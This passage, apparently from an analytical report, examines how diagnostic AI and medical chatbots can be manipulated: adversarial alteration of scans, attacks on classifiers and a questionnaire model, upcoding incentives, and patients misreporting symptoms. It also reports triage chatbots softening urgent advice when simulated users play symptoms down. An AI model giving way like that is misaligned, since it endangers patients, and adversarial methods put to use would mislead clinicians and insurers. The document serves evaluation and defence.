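So far every error has counted the same. Samsinger and colleagues also assume this, but they note that errors on manipulated inputs might be more serious. If such an error is *r* times as serious as an ordinary one, the difference s_A − s_C in the formula must be multiplied by *r*. With the worked example's rates and *r* = 10, the break-even share falls from 4.8% to 0.5%.

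A manipulator has reason to choose valuable cases. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) finds that an attacker should imitate normal behaviour, but only in the patterns that bring him the highest payoff. This makes it plausible that *r* is often above 1 but does not prove it, because the attacker's gain may differ from the patient's loss. A clinic that falsely records a disease to earn a fee may cost an insurer a lot of money but barely harm the patient, unless the patient is then treated for it.

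### Many copies of one model

One model may serve hundreds of hospitals, whereas each clinician is a different person. Suppose a method of manipulation has a 10% chance of working on the model and the same chance of working on any one clinician. An attacker who used it at 100 hospitals without testing it first would succeed ten times on average in either case. But if identical copies of the model respond identically, the method would work on the model at all 100 hospitals or at none. With independent clinicians, it would almost always work in at least one hospital and almost never in all of them.

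This matters because a manipulator can experiment first. If he tries 22 unrelated methods on one copy, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. He can then use that method at all 100 hospitals. A method that misled one clinician would still have a 10% chance of misleading the next. So the model's error rate on manipulated cases could reach 90% even though it resists any single method as well as a clinician does.

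Independent judgement protects best against people who want to repeat a fraud on a large scale. It does not help against a patient who needs only one false certificate, because he can visit 22 doctors and have the same 90% chance that one of them will believe him. If all of them relied on the same model, a refusal at the first visit would mean a refusal at all the others.

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), it is increasingly common in healthcare and other fields, partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate for each user alone and nothing unexpected happens. Their theorem is about screening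 applicants, and it applies only loosely to diagnosis because hospitals do not compete for patients as employers compete for candidates. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds that using several algorithms has an informational advantage over using one, provided that the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. A defender of diagnostic AI would deny that this condition holds, since the argument for the software is that it is better than the alternatives.

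Buying from different companies may not make errors independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company were more alike, but accurate models also tended to share errors across companies. This undermines the assumption that a second vendor provides an independent check, although the study used ordinary exam questions that nobody had manipulated, so it does not show that a trick that works on one model will work on another.

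How independent clinicians are of one another depends on the task. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes their mistakes partly to temporary states such as fatigue and partly to habits such as overweighting diagnoses they have seen recently. These vary between doctors, though a model trained on medical writing may also absorb some of doctors' mental shortcuts. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so their copies are less uniform than the example above assumed. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to pick out artificial chest X-rays. The radiologists recognised 45% of them. They hardly agreed on which of the more realistic kind, made from a real patient's X-ray, were fake. Their agreement was 0.129 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is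 perfect, so someone who sent the same fake to several of them could not have counted on the same response from each.

*CT-GAN* (2019) had a very different result. Three radiologists and a lung cancer screening model read the same 80 CT scans, 60 of which the researchers had altered by adding or removing signs of cancer. The changes misled nearly everyone, and the diagnoses agreed closely, at 0.84 on a similar scale. Clinicians, too, can therefore make the same mistakes as one another if the false evidence is convincing.

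### A share that depends on the system

The break-even formula treats *q* as given, but people decide whether to attempt a manipulation partly by how likely it is to work. Samsinger and colleagues derive the threshold. If an attempt costs *O*, a success brings *G* and a failure costs a penalty *P*, an attempt pays when its chance of success exceeds

(*O* + *P*) / (*G* + *P*).

Suppose a fraud costs $50 to attempt, earns $1,000 if it works and costs another $500 if it fails. To break even, it must work 550/1,500, or about 37%, of the time. Against a clinician who is fooled 10% of the time, the fraudster would lose $400 per attempt on average. Against an AI that is fooled 90% of the time, he would gain $800. Replacing the clinician with the AI could therefore prompt the very fraud that makes the AI a bad choice. Samsinger and colleagues think that the penalty and the cost are usually negligible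 for attacks on classifiers, in which case the break-even rate is near zero and a rational attacker always attacks. Medicine may be different, since a doctor caught falsifying records can lose her licence.

Evaluators should therefore compare the AI's error rate at the level of manipulation it attracts with the clinician's error rate at the level she attracts. If nobody tries to deceive the clinician, her error rate stays at 5%, and the AI in the worked example is no longer more accurate than she is once 4.5% of its cases are manipulated, a slightly lower share than before.

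A hospital could also exploit the threshold by sending a random third of cases to the AI and the rest to clinicians. If the fraudster could not tell which he would get, his chance of success would be about 37% and he would just break even. If the AI received a smaller share, he would lose money. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* likewise concludes that a defender must randomise. However, the error rate on honest cases would be about 3.7%, compared with 1% for the AI alone.

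### The case for the software

Several of these assumptions are unfavourable to the AI, especially the assumption that clinicians are much harder to fool. The CT-GAN experiment contradicts it for at least one kind of manipulation. Counted by patient, the model was wrong on 56 of the 60 altered scans, and the three radiologists were wrong on 57, 57 and 56. (The paper's text describes the AI as completely fooled, but its results table shows that the model still found cancer in four patients whose tumours the researchers had tried to erase.) On the 20 untouched scans, the model and the radiologists made one error between them. At these rates there is no break-even share, and software that does better than clinicians on ordinary cases would keep its lead. The radiologists' errors are unsurprising, because the researchers changed what the scans showed and the radiologists had little else to go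 on. The result does not apply to changes that only a machine would respond to.

Manipulation may also be very rare. If one case in 1,000 is manipulated, and the pessimistic error rates for those cases still apply (90% for the AI and 10% for the clinician), the AI's overall error rate would be 1.1% and the clinician's 5.0%. In 10,000 cases, a hospital that refused the AI would avoid eight errors on manipulated cases but make 400 more on ordinary ones. An error caused by manipulation would have to be about 50 times as harmful as an ordinary error to justify the refusal. Samsinger and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that if an attacker can influence only a small share of inputs, the more accurate model is the better choice even though it is easier to fool.

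The 400 patients with avoidable errors matter as much as the eight, but they are harder to notice because nobody investigates a missed tumour as fraud. Anyone who rejects accurate software because somebody might manipulate its inputs needs at least a rough estimate of *q*.

### What would settle the comparison

Researchers would need the false-positive and false-negative rates on both ordinary and manipulated cases, the consequences of each kind of error, and the share of manipulated cases to expect under each arrangement. They would also need to know how often the same manipulation works on different copies of a model, different models and different clinicians. Studies of ordinary accuracy supply only the two error rates on ordinary cases.

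The clinician's error rate under manipulation is the most neglected measure. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues altered mammograms by inserting or removing cancerous tissue. The altered versions misled an AI in 69% of the cases it had originally classified correctly (251 of 363). Five radiologists recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes, but Zhou and colleagues asked them only whether an image was real, not whether it showed cancer, and left the effect on diagnosis to later work.

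Noticing a fake is a different task from diagnosing a patient. A radiologist may take an altered image for real and still see the cancer in it, or may reject a real image and delay a diagnosis. It would therefore be a mistake to count every unnoticed fake as a wrong diagnosis. Combined with the ordinary error rates of the chemotherapy example, that count would give a break-even share of about 9% for the most observant radiologist and no break-even share for the least observant, who missed 71% of the fakes.

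A better design would ask clinicians and software to make a diagnosis from the same inputs. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* did this with blurred mammograms. Ten radiologists read the same 720 examinations, each blurred to a different degree for each reader, and judged whether each breast was malignant. The same procedure would work with deliberate alterations that, unlike blurring, target the weaknesses of clinicians or software.

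Even then, testing clinicians and software on the same files would not always be fair. If someone has optimised an image to mislead the software, clinicians will probably do well on it, and their error rate will look reassuringly low. A manipulator who had to deceive clinicians would choose something else, such as a rehearsed story or a scan borrowed from another patient. A comparison meant to help a hospital decide whether to replace clinicians with software should therefore test each against the manipulation that works best on it, by a person with the same aim, access and budget. Identical files are useful when both examine the same patient, because they show how often the clinician is right on the inputs that mislead the software.

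## Who gains from misleading a diagnostic system, and what they need

To test a system against a realistic manipulator, evaluators have to work out who would profit from a wrong diagnosis and could bring one about. An attempt is likely when five conditions hold:

1. the diagnosis affects a decision worth influencing;
2. the manipulator has access to something the system receives or learns from;
3. the manipulator knows enough about the system to choose a change that will probably work;
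4. the chance of detection is low;
5. there is no cheaper way to get the same decision.

The break-even rule of Samsinger and colleagues covers the first four. A valuable decision raises the gain. Access and knowledge make an attempt cheaper and more likely to succeed, and detection brings the penalty. But the rule compares an attempt only with doing nothing, so a fraud it counts as profitable can still never happen because another fraud costs less.

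The table applies the conditions to six parties. The first three rows build on scenarios by Finlayson and colleagues, and the other three are inferences from the conditions alone.

| Party | Decision worth influencing | Input within reach | Knowledge of the system | Chance of detection | Cheaper way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Payment for a procedure | Images, notes and codes it produces itself | Sees which claims succeed | Low in borderline cases | Choosing a better-paid code |
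| Insurer | Whether it must cover a treatment | Images sent with claims | High if it runs the software | Higher, since the doctor has the original | Delaying or disputing claims |
| Trial sponsor | Approval of a drug or device | Scans from trial sites | High if the regulator names the software in advance | Moderate, since many people handle the data | Choosing a favourable end point |
| Product seller | Diagnoses that lead to sales | Mostly public text that developers may train on | Low | Low if the text resembles ordinary promotion | Advertising |
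| Outside attacker | Harm to a patient, or a ransom | None without breaking into a network | Varies | High once staff notice the break-in | Stealing or locking records |
| Insider | A favour, a bribe or a grudge | Files on the hospital's system | Moderate | Depends on access logs | Editing the final report |

Providers can most easily meet the conditions for misleading a diagnostic system, because they produce its inputs in their ordinary work. An outside attacker who has broken into a hospital's network can demand money for its records without knowing anything about classifiers, and an insider who can edit the final report doesn't need to mislead the software.

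### Why medicine is an attractive target

In their 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues argue that medicine combines strong motives to manipulate diagnostic AI with technical weaknesses. The motives come mostly from how US healthcare pays for treatment. Doctors record each patient's condition with standard diagnosis codes, and payment often depends on the code. Some providers upcode, recording a more severe or better-paid diagnosis than the patient's condition supports. Insurers use staff and software to find unjustified codes, and often demand a particular test as proof. Finlayson and colleagues expect insurers to start asking for an algorithm's confirmation as well, and anyone who could change the algorithm's output could then influence the payment.

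Fraud involves large sums, though estimates are rough because undetected fraud is not counted. The preprint cites a figure of up to $272 billion for the United States in 2011. *From expansion to intelligent governance*, a review of health insurance reform in China, repeats an estimate by a US anti-fraud association that fraudulent claims make up 3% to 10% of health spending.

Among the technical weaknesses, Finlayson and colleagues list ambiguous diagnoses first. If specialists disagree about an image, a reviewer cannot easily show that somebody manipulated the result. Medical images are also highly standardised. A hospital fixes the patient's position and the exposure, so an attacker does not need a change that works from many distances and in different light, as they would to fool a self-driving car.

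Shared designs make it easier for an attacker to learn what they need to know about a system. In 2018, nearly all of the most successful published medical classifiers were adapted from a small set of networks first trained on everyday photographs. The substitute model in a black-box attack could therefore have the same design as the real one, and in the preprint's experiments, changes made to mislead one network often misled another of the same design. Developers who build on MedGemma today share its parameters as well as its design, and anyone can download those parameters.

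The last weakness is slow updating. As recently as 2013, most US hospitals still used the 1978 edition of the diagnosis codes, although its successor had appeared in 1990. Finlayson and colleagues infer that flaws in medical software could persist for years. The comparison is loose, because a hospital's whole billing system uses the codes, and a vendor can probably replace a single classifier more easily.

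### The dermatologist, the trial sponsor and the insurer

US dermatologists usually earn a fee for each procedure. The preprint mentions one in Florida who performed more than 3,000 unnecessary operations and received a 22-year prison sentence. To prevent such fraud, an insurer might pay for removing a mole only if a classifier confirms from a photograph that surgery is necessary. A dishonest dermatologist could then add an invisible pattern to the photograph so that the classifier always gave the answer he wanted. If he did this only with borderline moles, a human reviewer would find it very hard to prove fraud.

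This dermatologist has a motive and full access. His main problem is that he doesn't know how the classifier works, because it belongs to the insurer, so he would need a black-box attack. He might also get caught if a laboratory examined the tissue he removed, because its reports would show how often the mole was harmless, and an insurer could compare them with the classifier's results. The attack would again allow the kind of fraud that the classifier was supposed to stop.

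The trial sponsor has more at stake. Researchers often judge a cancer drug partly by whether tumours shrink on scans, and the FDA might one day require software to measure the shrinkage. A sponsor that altered the scans imperceptibly could practically guarantee a good result, even if it later published the images. The preprint cites a median revenue of up to $1.67 billion per cancer drug four years after approval.

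The trial's design would limit what the sponsor could do. If the trial compared each patient's scans before and after treatment, the sponsor could make the drug look effective by altering every later scan. In a placebo-controlled trial, the same alteration would improve both groups' results and leave the difference between them roughly the same. To favor the drug, the sponsor would have to know which patients received it, which a properly blinded trial conceals until the end.

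An insurer would usually want the opposite error. In the preprint's example, the government requires insurers to cover eye surgery for any patient whom the software diagnoses with diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The insurer could add noise to mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify. Patients could then go without surgery they need, so this manipulation might do more harm than the dermatologist's. It may also be easier to discover, because the ophthalmologist has the original image and a reason to contest the refusal.

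### Between fraud and permitted presentation

Everyone in these three scenarios falsifies an image. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), the *Science* article mentioned earlier, also describes manipulations that might involve no false statement. In one illustration, a hypothetical algorithm reads a patient's notes and rates the risk of opioid abuse as high. Replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" and alcohol "abuse" with "dependence" changes the rating to low. A doctor could have chosen either wording for honest reasons.

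The article also describes a hypothetical physician who is certain that her patient desperately needs an opioid but expects the insurer's algorithm to refuse it. She might add phrases or codes that an algorithm has selected to secure approval. She wants to help the patient, but she may be wrong about what the patient needs, and the insurer introduced the check because doctors had prescribed too many opioids.

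Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues found that the website of the Endocrine Society, a professional association, advised providers not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay. It recommended billing instead for the specific diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Providers who followed this advice added nothing false, but they left out a true diagnosis because of its effect on the insurer's decision.

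A ban on false statements would not cover such omissions, or a dermatologist who turns the camera to an angle at which the classifier errs. A ban on wording chosen to influence an algorithm would cover them, but investigators would have to prove that a doctor wrote "lumbago" for that reason. Either way, a risk rating is unreliable if a permitted synonym can change it.

### Upcoding in Medicare Advantage

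Upcoding provides the best measured evidence of how organisations behave when diagnoses determine payment. Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over, lets members choose cover from a private insurer through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer according to how sick its members are, using a published formula that converts the diagnoses the insurer reports into a payment. The formula predicts costs rather than diseases, so it is not diagnostic AI, but it gives insurers the same incentive to change the inputs.

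Insurers also meet the five conditions. The payments are large, insurers supply the data, the formula is public, and penalties are rare. Insurers can hire contractors to search old records for further diagnoses, which may well cost less than any technical attack.

MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that the government will spend $76 billion (14%) more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would under traditional Medicare. According to the report, this extra spending raises the premiums that all Medicare beneficiaries pay by about $11 billion.

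The $76 billion measures the combined effect of favourable selection and coding intensity, not fraud. Favourable selection means that the plans attract people who cost less than the formula predicts. Coding intensity means that the plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would for similar people. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *New Data Suggests MA Overpayments of $1.2 Trillion Over the Next Decade* projects that the overpayments will cost Medicare's hospital trust fund $520 billion over ten years, and attributes $200 billion of that to coding. If the same proportion applied in 2026, coding would account for about $29 billion of the $76 billion.

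Insurers dispute such estimates. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme. It puts coding intensity only 1.5% to 2% higher than in traditional Medicare. Even 1.5% would be more than $9 billion, since MedPAC's $76 billion equals 12% of all payments to the plans, which implies a total of about $630 billion.

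Companies also differ widely from the average. Health Capital Consultants' *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Under the Microscope* reports MedPAC's finding that eight organisations had a coding intensity more than 20% above traditional Medicare. In contrast, 16% of members were in plans whose coding intensity was below the level CMS already adjusts for.

Additional diagnoses can also be correct. Insurers say their home visits and screening find diseases that traditional Medicare misses, and a high diagnosis rate alone cannot show whether that claim is true.

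### Finding the likely gamers

An auditor who simply investigated the insurers reporting the most disease might pick those with the sickest members. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, propose a way to compare organisations that serve different people. They assume that organisation *p*, whose members have a disease at the true rate *d*\*, reports the rate *d* that maximises

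*R*(*d*) − λ_p *c*(*d* − *d*\*).

Here *R* is the payment, *c* is the cost of exaggerating, and λ_p describes how strongly the organisation is deterred from gaming. In their example, one plan has a λ_p of 10 and a true rate of 5%, but reports 10%. Another has a λ_p of 30 and a true rate of 12%, but reports about 14%. The second plan reports more disease, but the first exaggerates three times as much.

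Nobody outside the plans knows the true rates, and Chang and colleagues prove that λ cannot be calculated without those rates. They also prove that the plans can still be ranked by λ, given an estimate of what each would have reported about the same patients. Their method treats the plan like a drug in a medical study and estimates how switching a patient from one plan to another would change the reported diagnoses. The plan that would report more disease in the same people has the lower λ.

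To test this, the researchers simulated 20 organisations and set the λ of each. When the organisations' populations differed strongly, auditing the seven ranked highest by the best causal method caught an average of 86% of the five worst offenders. A standard method that looks for unusual data points caught 52%. Ranking by reported rates did worse than chance when the differences were strongest. When the populations were alike, the causal method lost its advantage.

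The test on real data is much less convincing. Chang and colleagues used the records of 37,893 people in Medicare to rank US states, rather than insurers, by how readily providers diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes, then compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's healthcare. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29 (p = 0.036), with the share of outpatient physical and speech therapy providers that are for-profit. About five of 104 comparisons would reach p < 0.05 by chance, so this is weak evidence that the ranking measures gaming. The method also treats every remaining difference in reporting as gaming, even if some providers are better at finding diabetes.

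*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate false diagnoses from real changes in health. It uses the fact that a serious disease raises the risk of death, while a false entry in a record does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease raises the risk of death within a year by 20 percentage points in traditional Medicare, where insurers have no incentive to report it falsely. If the same diagnosis raises the risk by only 15 points among a private insurer's otherwise similar members, about a quarter of that insurer's diagnoses of the disease are probably false.

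The researchers applied the method to people who had switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan, because their earlier diagnoses were made without that incentive. They examined two diagnoses that raise payments and two that do not, and found significant misreporting only for the two that raise payments. One of these was protein-calorie malnutrition, which CMS later removed from the payment formula. For the other, they analysed five insurers separately and found misreporting rates significantly above zero at two of them.

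This is stronger evidence than a high rate of diagnosis, but it depends on the disease being equally deadly in both groups. If private insurers find more mild cases, as they claim, those patients will die less often and the method will count some true diagnoses as false. The result for unpaid diagnoses partly answers this objection, since better screening should find mild cases of those diseases too, but an insurer may search harder for the diseases it is paid for.

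### Choosing inputs that resist gaming

The government can change the payment formula instead of looking for offenders. HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts to Curb Costs* (2026) attributes most of the fall in extra spending, from $84 billion in 2025 to $76 billion in 2026, to a new version of the formula. CMS has removed some diagnoses that insurers could easily add, and it no longer pays more for diabetes with complications than without.

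In *Strategic Feature Selection*, Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026) ask whether removing the most easily gamed diagnoses from the formula is the best policy. In their model, insurers exaggerate a diagnosis more when it has a larger weight in the formula and when it is easier to exaggerate. Removing the diagnosis stops the gaming but also discards information about who is sick. Another option is ridge regression, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights and so makes exaggeration less profitable.

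They conclude that the two measures must be chosen together. An easily gamed diagnosis may be worth keeping with a smaller weight if it predicts costs well, but dropping it is better when another diagnosis provides much the same information and is harder to fake.

Kaur and colleagues tested this on simulated data for 5,000 Medicare beneficiaries, with upcoding that matched published estimates. After manipulation, a formula with 25 diagnoses had about 40% less prediction error than one that used only ridge regression and kept all 30 diagnoses in the data. The 25-diagnosis formula also did better than one that excluded the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to coding intensity, even though it kept all six of those groups that occurred in the data.

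The simulation favoured the method because the simulated insurers responded exactly as the model assumes, and the method was given the cost of each manipulation. Real insurers differ, and nobody knows their costs precisely. Still, the result is a reason not to remove an input from a diagnostic system just because somebody could falsify it. Pain, for instance, is easy to feign, but a system that ignored it would miss some sick people.

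### The easier ways to cheat

The main objection to the scenarios of Finlayson and colleagues is that there are easier ways to commit fraud than an attack that requires knowledge of machine learning. Upcoding, for example, requires no adversarial noise. A dermatologist who wants the classifier to find melanoma could send a photograph of someone else's melanoma, and someone with money could bribe the person who signs the report.

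The preprint responds that insurers could detect substituted images, because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs can be as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search its files for a picture already submitted under another name. Adversarial noise would pass both checks, because it need not change the features that identify the patient. According to the *Science* article, fraudsters would probably start by swapping images, and subtle alteration would become worthwhile only after insurers introduced checks.

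An insurer may not be able to detect a substituted image. A new patient has no earlier images to compare, and a search for duplicates won't find a borrowed photograph that nobody has submitted before. Substitution would therefore remain easier for someone who needs only one false result, while adding noise to images would suit a clinic that wants hundreds of false results from its own patients.

Every bribe creates a witness, and a large fraud might require many bribes, whereas one person can alter a thousand files alone. The dermatologist in the example has nobody to bribe, because he takes the photograph and submits the claim himself. Bribery would make more sense for an outsider who has no access to the images.

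The objection is a good reason to expect crude methods first, so evaluators should test for borrowed images, selective notes and false codes before invisible noise. But it doesn't make manipulation unlikely. Medicare Advantage insurers had an easy method available, and by most estimates their extra coding costs billions of dollars a year.

### Incidents and demonstrations

The real cases described here show that motives exist and that people act on them, but none is an attack on diagnostic AI. The Florida dermatologist deceived people and insurers, and upcoding exploits a payment formula. The *Science* article also cites evidence that some physicians exaggerate how long patients were under anaesthesia, which affects a bill but not a diagnosis.

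The attacks on diagnostic AI are demonstrations. Finlayson and colleagues attacked three classifiers they had built for the purpose, and the altered CT scans and mammograms described earlier came from researchers' experiments. This work shows that such attacks are technically possible, but none of them targeted a patient or insurer.

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, to which two of them belonged, also said that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside research. Both statements came seven years before Vara's certificate and the clearance of Bayesian Health's sepsis software, so they are not evidence about the products hospitals use now.

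Even in 2019, the lack of known attacks was weak evidence that none had occurred, because an investigator who has only the altered image may mistake a successful attack for an ordinary error. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that scanners and cameras store a hash, a short code computed from the file, at the moment of capture. If the image that reaches the classifier has a different hash, the file has changed since capture. This check would detect added noise, but not a photo of someone else's mole taken with the clinic's own camera.

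Investigators could also look for patterns across many cases, as researchers do with upcoding. If a classifier found melanoma far more often at one clinic than at others with similar patients, and laboratory tests showed that most of the removed moles were harmless, the clinic would deserve an audit even if every photograph looked genuine.

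## Patients who misreport or withhold symptoms

A patient can mislead a triage chatbot without altering a file or knowing anything about machine learning, because the chatbot relies almost entirely on what she types. Strategic misreporting is giving a false, selective or exaggerated account to get a particular decision. Many inaccurate accounts are not strategic, though, and the text alone rarely shows why a symptom is missing.

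| Kind of report | Clinical example | Does the patient want to influence the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A healthy employee reports vomiting to get a sick note | Yes |
| Exaggeration | A patient with moderate back pain calls it unbearable to get a scan | Yes |
| Selective omission | A driver mentions his headaches but not his blackout | Yes |
| Learned phrasing | A patient describes a real headache in words that, she has read, lead to an urgent appointment | Yes, though every word may be true |
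| Honest under-reporting | A patient forgets an earlier episode of numbness in her arm | No |

Phrasing can greatly change a chatbot's medical advice even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes an Oxford study in which members of the public consulted chatbots about medical scenarios. Two users described the same scenario slightly differently. One called the headache the worst ever, and the chatbot told that user to go to the emergency room. The other left that out, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying at home, although the condition was life-threatening. Other patients therefore have a reason to learn the phrase that led to the emergency referral.

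Patients often give inaccurate reports in ordinary medicine. *MedDialBench* (2026), a test of how language models cope with difficult patients, cites research in which 60% to 81% of patients said they had withheld relevant information from clinicians. It also cites an estimate that patients exaggerate or fabricate symptoms in 15% to 50% of clinical assessments, depending on the context. That range is too wide for a triage service to know what to expect. Also, someone who hides an embarrassing habit may not be seeking any particular decision.

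Patients also give incomplete histories because they forget details or lack the words to describe them. According to *VeriSim* (2026), which simulates patients who communicate badly, 36% of US adults have limited health literacy, and only 17.4% of people whose brain scans showed a stroke reported having had one. Some of those strokes may never have caused noticeable symptoms, so the second figure probably exaggerates how much people forget.

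### When patients do not want an accurate diagnosis

A patient with chest pain and nothing else at stake wants the right diagnosis. A wrong one may serve her better if she cares less about treatment than about another decision that depends on the diagnosis, such as how soon she sees a doctor or whether she gets a prescription, sick leave or a disability benefit. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) lists risks for AI that interviews patients, and includes medication, disability papers and work excuses among the incentives for fabricating symptoms.

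Other decisions give patients a reason to appear healthier than they are. A lorry driver may hide a seizure because he could lose his licence if he is diagnosed with epilepsy. A new mother may deny feeling low because she fears the consequences of a psychiatric label. Both may do this even though an accurate diagnosis would probably be better for their health.

A false report can also lead to a correct decision. KIOS describes a second study in which chatbots treated 52% of emergencies as less serious than they were, though OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT. If a chatbot underestimates urgency that often, a patient who exaggerates a real emergency may only be compensating for its error. An evaluator who counted every exaggeration that changed the output as harmful would therefore overstate the harm.

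Playing symptoms down is more dangerous. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots in three deployments, with about 5,000 simulated conversation turns. The chatbots usually chose the right level of urgency at first, then softened their advice when the simulated user made light of the symptoms without adding clinical information. This happened with bleeding in pregnancy, reduced fetal movements and suspected meningitis in a child. Real patients might resist going to hospital because of fear, cost or a disrupted schedule. They may rate a chatbot well for giving way, so user feedback alone would not reveal the problem.

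The simulation does not show how often real patients push back like this. But there is some evidence that other irrelevant remarks have a similar effect. In *I Invented a Headache to Test AI. Here's What I Found*, the physician Bobby Dubois describes a study in which ChatGPT Health advised less urgent care when a case mentioned that a relative or friend thought the problem was minor.

### When a false report pays

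The school-admissions model of Hardt and colleagues also fits patients. In symbols, a person with true features *x* reports *x*′ instead when

*v*(*x*′) − *v*(*x*) > *c*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *v* is the value to that person of the decision a report leads to, and *c* is the burden of making the change. For a patient, that burden could include learning what to say, feeling guilty, risking discovery and undergoing unpleasant tests for an invented complaint.

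Suppose a chatbot scores urgency from 0 to 10 and offers a same-day appointment to anyone who scores at least 6, which is the right cut-off if patients answer honestly. A same-day appointment is worth $60 to each patient, and each point of exaggeration costs them $25. Patients will then exaggerate by up to two points, which costs $50, but not by three, which costs $75. Everyone with a true score of 4 or 5 can therefore profit from claiming a 6.

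If the service raises the cut-off to 8, those patients can no longer benefit from exaggerating. But patients with a true score of 6 or 7, who need the appointment, now have to exaggerate to get it. The table shows the results for 1,000 imaginary patients, of whom 650 have a true score below 4, 200 have a score of 4 or 5, 100 have a score of 6 or 7, and 50 have a score of 8 or more.

| Cut-off | Who exaggerates when it pays | Appointments | Given to people who don't need one | Refused to people who need one |
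|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nobody | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Half of patients | 250 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | Everybody | 350 | 200 | 0 |
| 8 | Nobody | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 | Half of patients | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 8 | Everybody | 150 | 0 | 0 |

The higher cut-off works perfectly if everybody exaggerates, but 100 patients have to lie to get care they need. If only half exaggerate, it prevents 100 unnecessary appointments but turns away 50 honest patients with urgent problems.

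Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm of each error. Let σ be the share of patients who exaggerate when it pays, and let refusing an urgent patient be *w* times as bad as giving an unnecessary appointment. The lower cut-off wastes 200σ appointments, and the higher one refuses 100(1 − σ) urgent patients, so raising the cut-off helps only if

σ > *w* / (*w* + 2).

The change helps only if more than a third of patients are willing to exaggerate, assuming both errors are equally bad. If a refusal is ten times as bad as the other error, the threshold rises to five in six.

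Hardt and colleagues prove that a designer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs are separable, meaning that the cost depends on one number for the starting point and another for the end point, as in the triage example. For costs in general, they show that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. They assume that everyone misreports whenever doing so benefits them, as in the two "Everybody" rows, so their measure of accuracy doesn't include the honest patients whom a stricter rule would refuse.

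*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) reviews later work that relaxes this assumption by letting people differ in how easily they can adapt to a rule and how well they understand it. A patient whose sister is a nurse may know which symptoms count as urgent, while someone with limited health literacy may not. The higher cut-off would then favour the patient with the better-informed family over a sicker patient who answered honestly.

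Podimata also distinguishes gaming from real improvement. A man who falsely tells a heart-risk calculator that he has stopped smoking is gaming it, but a man who stops smoking to get a better score has reduced his risk. Making the score unresponsive to any change in behaviour would remove a useful incentive.

The service could instead keep the cut-off secret, but Hardt and colleagues consider this a weak defence because rules leak and outsiders can often learn them from the service's decisions. A patient could also repeat the conversation with different answers until the advice changed.

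A better remedy is to make false reports more expensive. If each false point cost $65, nobody in the example would exaggerate by even one point, and the cut-off could stay at 6. Checking a claim against a record or a measurement can have this effect, although honest patients also have to go through the check. Raising the cut-off does little against learned phrasing, because a memorised sentence might add several points with almost no effort.

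### Manipulated answers to a medical questionnaire

Most patients cannot work out the smallest set of false answers that would change a decision, but an algorithm can search for it. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, attacked software that learns by trial and error which question to ask next. After at most eight questions, the software predicts whether the person will die within four years. Liu trained it on answers to a US health survey, then altered the answers of 1,000 people it had classified correctly.

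Liu tried six standard white-box methods, each with seven limits on how much an answer could change. To keep the altered answers medically plausible, Liu wrote 247 rules and corrected answers that broke them. One rule prevented men from being listed as pregnant, and another prevented a 25-year-old's answer from changing from obese to underweight.

Averaged over the seven limits, the attack success rate ranged from 33% for the weakest method to 65% for the strongest. At the smallest limit, it ranged from 18% to 37%. These lower figures are more informative, because the largest limit let an answer move across its entire range. Liu concedes that such large changes would probably be noticed in a clinic.

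The plausibility check was also weaker than the paper's headline figure suggests. The paper claims a 97.6% success rate in generating plausible answers because 41 of 42 combinations of method and limit passed an initial check for impossible values. Only 35 preserved the expected relationships between answers. Several of the example rules concern blood sugar or blood pressure, neither of which is among the 50 survey items that Liu used.

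Even the smallest changes in the experiment differ from what a patient could do. They could move an answer by a twentieth of its range, but a patient asked whether she has ever had a heart attack can only answer yes or no. She also would not know the model's parameters. The experiment therefore shows that this questionnaire is fragile under a worst-case threat model, but it does not measure how often a lying patient would succeed.

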